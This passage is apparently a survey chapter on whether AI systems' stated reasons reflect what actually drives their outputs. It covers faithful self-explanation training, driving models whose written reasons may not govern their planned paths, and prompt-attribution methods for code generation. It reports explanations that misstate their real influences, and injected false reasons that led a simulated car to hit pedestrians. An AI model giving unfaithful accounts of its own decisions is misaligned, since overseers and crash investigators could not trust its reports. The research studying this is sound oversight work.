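Training a model to explain its answers faithfully is difficult because the correct explanations depend on what influenced that particular model, so nobody can write them in advance. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (December 2025) constructed approximate ones from the model's own behaviour in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They removed each word of an input in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. Then they trained the model to name that word, to delete it, or to replace it with one that would reverse the answer. To score an explanation, they edited the input accordingly and checked whether the model changed its answer.

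On a task of classifying the sentiment of short messages, a model with 13 billion parameters improved in all three styles:

| Style of explanation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most important word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Delete it from the text | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Change the text to reverse the answer | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training on the tasks' correct answers alone improved the scores little or not at all. Training in one style also helped with the others, which suggests that the model learned more than a format. The scores are low partly because a single word often does not decide the answer. Even the constructed explanations that named a word passed only 30.4% of the time. In a few combinations of task and style, training made the scores worse.

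*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, June 2026) found that training a model's internal states to encode facts about code did not make its explanations state those facts correctly. Small models were trained to describe short programs, and a checker supplied facts about each program, such as its time complexity (how its running time grows with input size). Training also adjusted the models so that an added classifier could predict these facts from their activations at the explanation. The classifier learned to match the checker perfectly, but the written explanations gave the right time complexity in only about 18% of the reviewed cases, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options.

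One program sorted a list by repeatedly finding its smallest remaining element. The model gave the correct time complexity, O(n²), in the structured labels next to its explanation, but the explanation described a program that adds up a list in a single pass, with complexity O(n). This failure is partly artificial, because the researchers had deliberately trained the models on explanations that did not match the code. The models were also versions of GPT-2, a 2019 design, so the 18% is not an estimate for current coding agents. The more general result is that making the classifier's part of the training objective up to 10,000 times as important did not improve the explanations, because that part never applied to the text the model wrote. Ananthula and Kumarappan recommend rewarding the generated text instead.

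In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues tested how two models of 8 billion parameters explained their own answers. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model decides that he wants to be helpful. If the word "secretly" is inserted before "stays late", the model might decide that he wants to take credit. The model received a reward if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. It therefore received no reward for repeating the whole question when the insertion had not changed the answer.

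The researchers measured the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. This correlation is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always match. It rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on tasks not used in training. If half of the insertions mattered and both kinds of error were equally common, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that the explanations correctly mentioned or omitted about 83% of the insertions.

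Before using rewards, the team had trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models' answers reached a similar correlation of over 0.66. But when asked to explain a decision, the models still tended to omit the influences they had correctly identified. An engineer might therefore learn more by asking such a model "did this comment change your answer?" than by asking "why 15?". The yes-or-no answers may not reflect introspection, because a model could instead learn which kinds of words usually change answers.

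The improvement from rewards mostly did not carry over to other kinds of influence. After training on random words, one of the two models became somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion, but the other did not. Training on opinions did not make either model better at disclosing the influence of random words. A coding agent trained to disclose one kind of influence would need separate tests for others, such as outdated comments, old specifications and the preferences of a lead engineer.

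## Driving models that state a reason before they steer

The braking network in the earlier examples decides without using words, but some newer driving models write a reason first. In an example from *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 writes "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane" and then plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. That sentence gives engineers a readable account of the decision, written before the car acts, but only if the planned path depends on it.

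Alpamayo is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Such a model receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. It converts the images into tokens, generates a reason, and outputs a trajectory, which is a list of positions the car should reach at set times. Other software steers the car along this path while the model prepares the next one. Some systems produce a new path ten times a second. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, notes that people can read such reasons and compare them with traffic rules. It also warns that a text may look like reasoning even when a separate part of the model produced the action.

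### How the text reaches the path

AutoVLA connects the stated reason to the steering most directly. Its vocabulary includes action tokens, which stand for physical movements, and it generates them after the reason, the same way it generates words. Each movement can therefore depend on the images and all the text before it.

ORION first answers three questions in writing: what the scene looks like, which objects matter, and what the car should do. It then processes the images and its answers together and condenses the result into a planning token, which is a list of numbers. A separate planner generates the path from this token without receiving the written answers.

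Alpamayo writes a single sentence. It stores activations for every token as it processes the images and writes. A second network, the action expert, uses these activations to turn random noise into a path in a few small steps.

In all three designs, information from the images also reaches the planner without passing through the written reason, so the path can be sensible whatever the text contains. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, tested how Alpamayo 1.5 plans without its written reason by removing only the reason's activations from what the action expert reads. In a simulator built from real drives, the model then got through 243 of 300 scenes without leaving the road or causing a collision, compared with 252 normally. When a small added controller adjusted how strongly the reason influenced each step, it got through 262. Each scene ran only once per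 setting, so the difference between 243 and 252 could be chance. In a separate test without driving, the plans were 3.3% closer to the recorded drives when the reason was missing, so the reason doesn't always help.

### Editing the reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasons instead of only removing them. The team, at the South Korean university KAIST, tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo 1.5 and its predecessor Alpamayo-R1. Each model first produced a reason and a path. The researchers then gave it the same images with an altered reason and measured the average distance between the new path and the original one. They made five kinds of edit:

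- Delete: remove the text.
- Filler: replace it with the same number of meaningless tokens, such as full stops.
- Swap: insert the decision from another scene.
- Rewrite: have a language model change the decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right.
- Negate: use a fixed template to deny the decision, for example by stating that there is no need to stop.

Even a harmless rewording can shift the path a little. The researchers therefore subtracted the shift that a paraphrase with the same meaning caused in the same scene. To give the remainder a scale, they compared it with the shift from blanking the cameras:

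relative effect = (shift from edit − shift from paraphrase) / shift from blank cameras

For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision shifted the path by 0.639 metres more than a paraphrase did, and blanking the cameras shifted it by 3.28 metres. The relative effect was 19.46%, the largest for any change of content in the study. The other percentages in this table follow from the published distances:

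| Model and test data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to a changed decision. A model that normally plans after writing a reason may plan badly when the text is missing, regardless of how much it uses the content. The comparison between models is imperfect because the three content edits covered the whole sentence in Alpamayo, but only the block that explains the action in AutoVLA and only the justification after the recommended action in ORION. The unedited text in AutoVLA and ORION could still have favoured the original decision.

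*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap for ORION by replacing all three of the model's written answers in the driving simulator CARLA. The text influences ORION's path, but not through its meaning. When the replacement described a pedestrian blocking the lane and told the car to stop, ORION drove faster, averaging 8.17 metres per second instead of 6.45. Another text made ORION plan shorter paths, and shuffling its words hardly changed the effect. Repeating the single word "depicts" to the same length roughly doubled the effect.

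Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its reason shifted the path no more than paraphrasing it did, while all three changes to the reason's content had clear effects. The original reason may usually match what the model would do from the images alone, so removing it changes little, as in the example of the two comments that each lead a model to write 15.

Manalu and colleagues call the connection between reason and path weak, but that judgement depends partly on comparing it with the effect of blanking the cameras. Blanking them hides the road, so few other changes could have a comparable effect. The rewritten decision shifted Alpamayo 1.5's position at the end of the planned path by an average of 2.09 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane. The measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the car moved the way the new text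 described.

### Removing the object from the images

A stated reason may name the real cause of a path even if the written sentence has no influence, because the images could produce both the sentence and the path. Manalu and colleagues therefore also used an image-editing model to erase the object each driving model had named, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. They then ran the driving model again to get a new reason and a new path. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

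None of the new reasons treated the erased object as still present, but the new path did not always match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it gave a reason for nudging left, but its path stayed about the same. The researchers give examples of such mismatches but do not report how often they occurred.

The change in the text shows that the text reflects the images, which is useful but not surprising. Testing whether the truck influenced the path would require comparing how the path changes when the truck is removed with how it changes when something irrelevant is removed, such as a parked car on the far side of the road. Manalu and colleagues describe no such comparison.

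### Stated direction and the shape of the road

The team's simplest check required no edits. They selected the scenes in which a model's reason committed it to moving left or right, and looked at which side the planned path ended on:

| Model and test data | Ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not reported |
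| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

For both Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the endpoint no better than chance. But the endpoint is a poor measure of a small manoeuvre on a bend. A car travelling at 36 kilometres per hour covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, just staying in the lane moves it 64² / (2 × 500), or about 4.1 metres, to the side. If the road bends right and the car moves 1.5 metres left to avoid a parked van, it still ends about 2.6 metres to the right of its initial heading.

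In the trash bin case, the road bent right, and the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. But relative to the lane, the car moved left, as the sentence stated, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. A check based on the endpoint would count this as a contradiction.

Yu and colleagues also measured how often such errors cause an automatic check to give the wrong answer. They had language models judge whether 100 of Alpamayo 1.5's paths matched the reasons given for them. People had already judged that 74 did. Given only the car's raw positions, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 15 of those 74 as mismatches. When it also received the car's position relative to the lane, it wrongly flagged 4. The instructions and examples also changed, so the lane positions may not account for the whole improvement.

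Curvature could therefore explain part of Alpamayo 1.5's low score, but probably not all of it. If left and right bends were equally common after either statement, they would push the agreement towards 50%, but the "left" and "right" endpoints should still differ by roughly the combined size of the nudges. The median gap was only 0.01 metres. There would be no gap if the car moved around an obstacle and returned to the middle of the lane within 6.4 seconds, or if the model's steering did not depend on its statement. Telling these apart would require measuring the same 155 paths against their lanes at the moment of the manoeuvre.

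AutoVLA's high score is not strong evidence of faithfulness either. The model receives driving instructions as input, so an instruction to turn left could produce both a reason for turning left and a left turn. The gap of 7.06 metres suggests many of its manoeuvres were turns, which are easy to recognise from the endpoint. Changing the decision in its text had much less effect than the high score would suggest. ORION is a clearer example of text that agrees with a model's driving without influencing it. Near obstacles and signals, its stated intention to speed up, slow down or keep its speed matched its planned speed in 74% to 100% of cases, according to Nguyen and colleagues, although the meaning of the text had no effect on the path.

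### Conflicting results for Alpamayo 1.5

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) reached a much more negative conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. The benchmark tests whether models recognise which parts of a scene affect the car. At an intersection, a green light may be the reason the car can proceed. A pedestrian beside the crossing does not affect the car yet but would after stepping onto the road, and a car parked at the roadside is irrelevant. From 850 recorded scenes, the researchers produced 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. They also constructed 1,000 paths the car should take under such changed conditions.

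Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing, although answers in an unreadable format counted as wrong. Across 13 models, accuracy on the questions barely correlated with the accuracy of the planned paths (about −0.1). These results don't settle whether any one model's stated reason influences its path, because a model can misjudge causes and still plan its path based on the reason it states.

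In a separate test, the researchers checked whether Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason affects the path it plans. They used a single scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light, and replaced the reason with five others, which called for caution, an emergency stop, fast acceleration, a left turn or a right turn. The planned paths did not measurably differ, even when the researchers hid the camera images, the car's recent motion, or both. They conclude that the action expert never uses the reason.

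Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite on two empty roads in CARLA:

| Study | Scenes | New reason | Change in Alpamayo 1.5's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manalu and colleagues | 349 recorded driving events | A different decision | 0.48 to 0.64 m on average, beyond the effect of a paraphrase |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2 simulated roads, several runs each | Stop for an invented pedestrian or car | 0.33 to 0.39 m less progress after 2 seconds |
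| Chembu and colleagues | 1 recorded scene | Five conflicting manoeuvres | No measurable change |

Unlike Manalu and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the plan changed in the direction the reason implied. Reasons to stop shortened the planned path, and a reason to accelerate lengthened it. The effects accumulated when the simulated car followed the new plans and received the same false reason each time. After 5.9 seconds, a car given an invented vehicle as its reason to stop was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. The distances for single plans therefore understate the effect that a persistent error in the text can have.

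Some of the disagreement comes from how much the images constrain the path. On an empty road, the car can either brake or continue, so the text can determine which it does. CARLA's graphics also differ from the real camera images on which NVIDIA trained Alpamayo, which probably makes the model rely less on the images. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their effect sizes as upper limits.

They also placed real obstacles on the simulated road and gave the model the false reason that the road was clear. The car always stopped without this text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false reason had no effect. Chembu and colleagues' scene may resemble this last case, with images and motion that leave the text little influence. An average effect like the one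 Manalu and colleagues measured can also include many scenes with no effect.

This doesn't explain why the paths remained unchanged when Chembu and colleagues hid both the images and the car's motion, which is when the reason should have had the most influence. Perhaps the new text never reached the action expert. Nguyen and colleagues guarded against such errors by reinserting the model's own sentence and confirming that the stored activations and the path were identical to the originals. Manalu and colleagues also reinserted the original text as a check, but Chembu and colleagues mention no comparable check in their account of the test. With hundreds of scenes on one side and only one on the other, the evidence favours the view that the text does influence Alpamayo 1.5, to a degree that depends on the scene.

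### Training the reason and the path to agree

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (July 2026), Foutter, Cercola and colleagues tried to train a driving model to match its stated reasons to its actions more closely. The model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre before it plans a path. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to classify five links in this chain as consistent or inconsistent, including whether the description fits the images and whether the path carries out the manoeuvre. Pinocchio's training labels came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On new examples, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent links, was 87%.

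The driving model then practised on about 100,000 American driving scenes. It received rewards for paths close to the recorded drive and for links that Pinocchio judged consistent. The researchers tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany against versions with other rewards:

| Training | All five links consistent | Path matches named manoeuvre | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewards | 27.7% | 60.1% | 6.12 m |
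| Reward for the path only | 43.4% | 73.6% | 4.17 m |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 57.5% | 78.3% | 4.28 m |
| Reward for the path and consistency | 61.4% | 82.5% | 4.32 m |

The consistency reward raised the share of fully consistent outputs by 18 percentage points compared with rewarding the path alone, but it also increased path error by about 4%. Its advantage over the expert-reasoning reward was only about 4 points. Gemini also judged the final results, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what Gemini accepts. In a check on 100 examples, Gemini had agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of judgments, depending on the link.

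Foutter and colleagues hoped that consistent reasoning would help most in rare emergencies. They added hazards such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes. Both the stated reason and the planned path were appropriate to the hazard in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes) after consistency training, and in 4.5% (about three) after training on the path alone. These numbers are too small to establish an improvement. The test also compared only planned paths, so it does not show how the car would have driven.

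The researchers acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. A model could learn to write reasons that fit its paths while computing the paths from the images alone. An editing test on the trained model could detect this.

Such tests suggest that training can make the text more influential. Reversing or swapping the decision had far more effect on Alpamayo 1.5 than on Alpamayo-R1, and Nguyen and colleagues found the same trend. They credit reinforcement learning, which in Alpamayo 1.5 included a reward for agreement between reason and path, but they also list a stronger base model and more data, either of which could have contributed. Manalu and colleagues, by contrast, report that the two models differ only in the later reinforcement learning.

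Giving the text more influence over the driving also makes its errors more dangerous, as the collisions with pedestrians showed. Seo and Joa's controller offers one way to limit this risk, because it can weaken that influence without removing it.

### What a crash investigator could use

If a car stores its reasons, a crash investigator has a statement from before the crash, which no later question could have influenced. Crane had no such statement after the PocketOS deletion. The investigator can compare the statement with the camera recording. Yu and colleagues did this for 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons and judged 50 unreliable. Of these, 43 contained a claim that the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. Reasons for staying in the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. If a car braked for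 no visible reason and its stored reason includes a vehicle that was not there, the investigator has a specific perception error to look into.

She can also compare the stated manoeuvre with the planned path, measured against the lane. Among the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the path, leaving only 74 of all 150 reasons both reliable and consistent with it. People judged 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore worth investigating, although most were harmless. One annotator assigned most of these labels, and the researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the rates may not apply to ordinary driving.

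The investigator could not conclude from "slow down for the pedestrian" that the pedestrian caused the car to slow down, even if the pedestrian was there and the car did slow down. ORION's text often agreed with its driving even though the meaning of the text didn't influence the driving. She also could not conclude that the model had failed to detect a pedestrian because the text didn't mention one, since the planner can use information from the images that the text leaves out. A single reason may also have controlled the car for only a tenth of a second. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo's reasons sometimes switch between turning left and turning right from one step to the next, so she would need the whole sequence of reasons.

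To find out what affected the car's path, she would have to rerun the model. She would need the original images, motion data, prompt and model version, as well as the random noise from which Alpamayo's action expert starts. She could begin by reinserting the original sentence. If that doesn't reproduce the recorded path, the record is incomplete or the procedure is faulty. She could then change the decision stated in the sentence and compare the effect with that of a paraphrase. She could also remove the pedestrian from the images and compare the effect with that of removing something irrelevant. If the car slows down however she changes the sentence, but continues when she removes the pedestrian, the sentence identified the cause correctly but didn't influence the path. If changing the sentence alone makes the car continue, the sentence helped to determine the path, and she would still need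 to find out why the model wrote it.

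## Changing the prompt to see what shaped the code: FeatureSHAP and CodeQ

An engineer who suspects that an outdated comment led a model to write 15 in a braking routine can delete the comment and generate the routine again. Attribution by removal repeats this for every part of the prompt and scores each part by how much the code changes. The engineer only needs to be able to rerun the model, and doesn't need its weights or an explanation from it.

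### How removals become shares

Deleting one part at a time can mislead when parts overlap or depend on each other, so two older methods remove parts in many combinations. LIME, from 2016, randomly removes or alters parts of an input and fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to how the output changes. The weights serve as the explanation. SHAP, from 2017, uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. The calculation adds the parts to an empty input one at a time and credits each with the average change it makes across all possible orders.

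Let N be the set of all n parts, and let v(S) be the value obtained from a selection S of them. In the form that *Genshin* (2024), a paper on defending language models against manipulated text, applies to tokens, the share of part i is:

φᵢ = Σ (over all S that do not contain i) [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i, and the second is what i adds when it joins them.

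Suppose a prompt consists of a specification, A, and a test, B. The value of a selection is the similarity between the code the model writes from it and the code it wrote from the full prompt. This similarity is 0 with neither part, 0.4 with A alone, 0.5 with B alone and 1.0 with both:

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| B, then A | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
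| Average (the share) | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The shares add up to the full similarity of 1.0. The calculation needs a result for every possible selection of parts, so two parts require 4 results, eight require 256 and twenty require more than a million.

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) reduces this work for language models by sampling. It tests every version of the prompt with exactly one token removed, plus a random sample of other token combinations. A token's score is the average similarity for the tested prompts that contain it, minus the average for those that don't.

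### Comparing one program with another

A classifier returns a single number, so its outputs are easy to compare. A code generator returns a program, and someone has to choose a measure of how similar two programs are. TokenSHAP compares weighted word counts, which can miss the differences that matter most for safety. Suppose the original program is `if distance_m < 25: brake()`, and two shortened prompts lead to these versions:

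| New program | Tokens that also occur in the original | Same decision at 1, 2, 3 ... 40 metres |
|---|---|---|
| `if distance_m > 25: brake()` | 7 of 8 (88%) | 1 of 40 |
| `if not distance_m >= 25: brake()` | 7 of 9 (78%) | 40 of 40 |

The dangerous program's text is more similar to the original than the equivalent program's text is. If a sentence in the prompt determines the direction of the comparison, removing it hardly changes the generated code's text, so the sentence gets a low score. A request for detailed comments could get a much higher score, because removing it could change much more of the text.

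*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FeatureSHAP, a version of this method for software engineering. It compares programs with CodeBLEU, which combines token-sequence overlap with similarity in syntax and data flow. This is better than counting words, but it could still miss the difference between the two programs in the first row of the table, because both pass the same distance and limit to a comparison. The researchers acknowledge that CodeBLEU may not fully capture whether two programs behave alike.

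They decided against using test results because the original program and the new one might both fail, leaving no difference to measure. Comparing the two programs' decisions over many distances, as in the last column, would avoid this problem. FeatureSHAP lets users replace the similarity measure, so an engineer could use this comparison for a routine whose inputs she can simulate.

### FeatureSHAP's scores for whole requirements

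FeatureSHAP scores parts of the prompt that a developer would recognise, such as the task description, a single requirement or a function signature. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the prompt into these parts, and the split can vary between runs. When the researchers repeated it ten times per prompt, the most common split appeared in 86% of runs on average.

They tested FeatureSHAP on generating Python code and on summarising it, using three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and the small commercial model GPT-4.1-nano. To measure fidelity, they inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt and kept only the cases in which the output stayed exactly the same. Such a sentence should get a share close to zero. It was either nonsense, such as a claim about zebras navigating caves, or a piece of another task's prompt. The journal version, by Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), added a comparison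 with TokenSHAP. For code generation, the average shares of the irrelevant sentence varied by model within these ranges:

| Method | Nonsense sentence | Text from another task |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureSHAP | 1.0–2.9% | 0.9–2.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, asked to estimate the shares | not tested | 1.4–2.8% |
| TokenSHAP | 4.4–10.2% | 6.7–10.7% |
| Random shares | 16.1–18.0% | 14.6–17.0% |

FeatureSHAP's low scores for the inserted sentence are weaker evidence than they seem. To save computation, the researchers tested only prompts with exactly one part missing. Removing the inserted sentence restores the original prompt, and they had already selected the cases in which both prompts produce the same program, so the sentence was almost certain to score lowest. TokenSHAP did not have this advantage, because it removes single tokens and leaves the rest of the sentence in place. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge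 that low scores for irrelevant parts are necessary but not sufficient. They did not test whether the parts that matter most score highest.

The selection also shows how sensitive the models are to their prompts. Only 127 to 395 of the 1,140 programming tasks remained in the nonsense test, depending on the model, although a limit on the number of parts had excluded only about 13%. In most of the excluded tasks, an irrelevant sentence changed the program at least slightly. Removing a part can therefore change the code for reasons unrelated to the part's content. Manalu and colleagues subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase when they edited the reasons of driving models, but FeatureSHAP does not make this kind of correction.

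In a survey, 37 people with experience of AI coding tools each assessed six explanations. The researchers recruited them from their academic network; 18 were doctoral students and 7 worked in industry. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. But participants rated faithfulness by judging whether the most highlighted parts were also the most important, and as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, such ratings measure plausibility. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but overlooked the others. In a braking project, those could include a requirement needed to prevent a collision.

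### CodeQ's search for sufficient tokens

CodeQ works in the opposite direction, adding tokens instead of removing them. Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, presented it at the software engineering conference ICSE. For each token in the generated code, it does the following:

1. It starts with an empty context.
2. It tries each earlier token in turn and keeps the one that makes the generated token most probable.
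3. It repeats this until the kept tokens are enough for the model to make the same prediction.

For the word "else" in one program, CodeQ selected tokens that included "if", "self" and an equals sign. CodeQ tests sufficiency and FeatureSHAP tests dependence, two criteria of faithfulness that can give conflicting results.

A model trained on complete text may behave erratically when it receives only a few scattered tokens, so the researchers first fine-tuned their models on inputs with randomly missing tokens. This makes the predictions more stable, but the explanations then describe the fine-tuned model, which may use its prompt differently from the original.

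Lists of tokens are hard to interpret, so CodeQ assigns each selected token to a category, such as loops, conditionals, punctuation or nouns, and combines the results from thousands of outputs. Khati and colleagues report that this reduces entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits, by over 50%. The reductions for their four sets of prompts were 46.4%, 52.2%, 52.2% and 49.9%, so the claim holds for two sets.

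The paper presents the reduction in entropy as evidence that the categories capture real patterns in the model's reasoning. However, grouping never increases entropy, and even meaningless groups can reduce it. For example, four equally common tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, and sorting them into any two pairs halves it to 1 bit. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show whether the chosen categories do better. The reported values are also hard to reconcile with the 30 categories in the paper's frequency table. Thirty categories can have an entropy of at most 4.9 bits, but the paper gives about 9.9 bits after grouping.

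The researchers applied CodeQ to codeparrot-small, a 110-million-parameter model that completes Python code, and concluded that the model relies more on shallow syntax than on program logic. In one set of prompts, punctuation appeared among the selected tokens about 36,600 times per trial, conditionals 328 times and loops 261 times. But these counts don't correct for the fact that code contains far more punctuation than loops. The paper's median probabilities, which indicate how strong a selected token's influence was, rank the three in the opposite order, with 0.092 for loops, 0.070 for conditionals and 0.058 for punctuation. The evidence that the model relies more on syntax is therefore weak, even for this small model.

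When a second model, BART-large, wrote tests for Java methods, the method under test had the most influence, with an average probability of 0.5, compared with 0.22 for its signature and 0.14 for the surrounding class. An engineer would hope for this order, since a test should depend mainly on the code it checks.

CodeQ's user study also had 37 participants. They looked at ten outputs, eight of them wrong, and marked the tokens they considered responsible. The researchers compared these choices with CodeQ's by Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. The similarity was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation. Two lists of seven tokens that share one have a similarity of 1/13, or about 0.077. Khati and colleagues conclude that the models reason differently from developers. But the participants could only guess what had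 influenced the model, and different sets of tokens may each be sufficient for the same prediction, so a low overlap doesn't show which list, if either, is wrong.

Of the participants, 78% found the explanations for code completion informative, but only 52% found the diagrams easy to read. The study did not compare the method with any other explanation method.

### When parts of the prompt interact

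In the earlier example of two comments that mention 15, either alone leads the model to write that number. Two comments can also lead to 15 only together, perhaps because one gives the number and the other identifies it as the braking distance. Let the value be 1 if the model writes 15 and 0 if it doesn't:

| | Either comment is enough | Both comments are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Value with neither comment | 0 | 0 |
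| Value with one comment | 1 | 0 |
| Value with both comments | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley share of each comment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of deleting one comment | none | the 15 disappears |

The shares are identical, but deleting a comment has opposite effects. An engineer who sees only the shares can't tell whether deleting one comment would fix the routine.

FeatureSHAP, as the researchers ran it, has a different weakness. It removes only one part of the prompt at a time, so if either of two comments is enough to produce the same code, both look irrelevant. Its scores in this setting also aren't true Shapley values. With the specification and the test, it would try only A alone, with a similarity of 0.4, and B alone, with 0.5. Before any rescaling, TokenSHAP's formula, on which FeatureSHAP builds, then gives A a score of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and B a score of 0.1, while the correct Shapley values are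 0.45 and 0.55. These raw scores always add up to zero in this setting, so they show only which removals changed the code more than average. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that adding other combinations made the estimates more accurate once the sample was large enough.

### Why a score may not answer "what if"

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. The journal PNAS published the work in 2024. It concerns questions about how a model's output would change if one input changed slightly, and it covers methods with two properties:

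- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a set of comparison inputs.
- Linearity: if a model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have on its own.

SHAP has both properties. Suppose a controller sets the braking force to 40 minus the distance in metres, and the comparison inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 40 metres. The average output is 20, which is also the output at a distance of 20 metres, so by completeness, the distance must get a score of zero there. But the force still rises by 1 for every metre closer, so a score of zero does not mean that the input has no effect.

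The problem is much worse for neural networks and other flexible models. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any score and any behaviour near the input in question, there is a model that has both. They build the model by adjusting its outputs far from that input, which changes the average but not the nearby behaviour. Someone who knows only the score therefore has no guarantee of predicting the nearby behaviour better than by random guessing.

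This is a worst-case result, and real networks might be more orderly than the constructed ones, so the researchers trained networks on eight standard table and image datasets. They used SHAP scores to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. The predictions were close to random guessing on both questions. On simple tables, other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input could do better.

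The theorem does not directly cover FeatureSHAP, because each prompt part has only two possible values, present or absent, and the shortcut of removing one part at a time isn't complete in the sense the theorem requires. But the two comments show that shares can also fail to answer "what if" questions about parts of a prompt. Removing parts can't show what would happen if the specification gave 30 metres instead of 25, because no tested prompt contains that number.

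Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. Scoring related parts as a group can also help, which for the two comments would mean deleting both at once. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs fail on some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, while scores for groups can succeed.

### Broken prompts and the cost of reruns

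Removing a part can leave a prompt that no developer would write. If a prompt says "The limit is 25 metres. Brake when the distance falls below it," deleting the first sentence leaves "it" with nothing to refer to. The model must then supply its own limit, and the new code shows how the model handles a broken request. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest replacing parts with suitable alternatives in future versions. Here, changing 25 to 30 would keep the prompt coherent and show whether the code changes with the number.

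Rerunning a model on changed prompts is quick and cheap for short tasks. With GPT-4.1-nano, FeatureSHAP needed about seven shortened prompts, 15 seconds and $0.002 per explanation of generated code, compared with about 142 prompts, 51 seconds and $0.015 for TokenSHAP. A coding agent may work for an hour and read dozens of files, so rerunning it takes far more time and money. At an hour per run, removing each of 50 files in turn would take 50 hours of agent time, and each removal could lead the agent to open different files.

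The number of evaluations CodeQ needs grows with the length of the prompt and the number of tokens it selects. Explaining a single generated token by selecting seven tokens from a 500-token prompt takes about 3,500 evaluations. CodeQ also requires access to the model's weights for the additional training, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

### How a reviewer can use the scores

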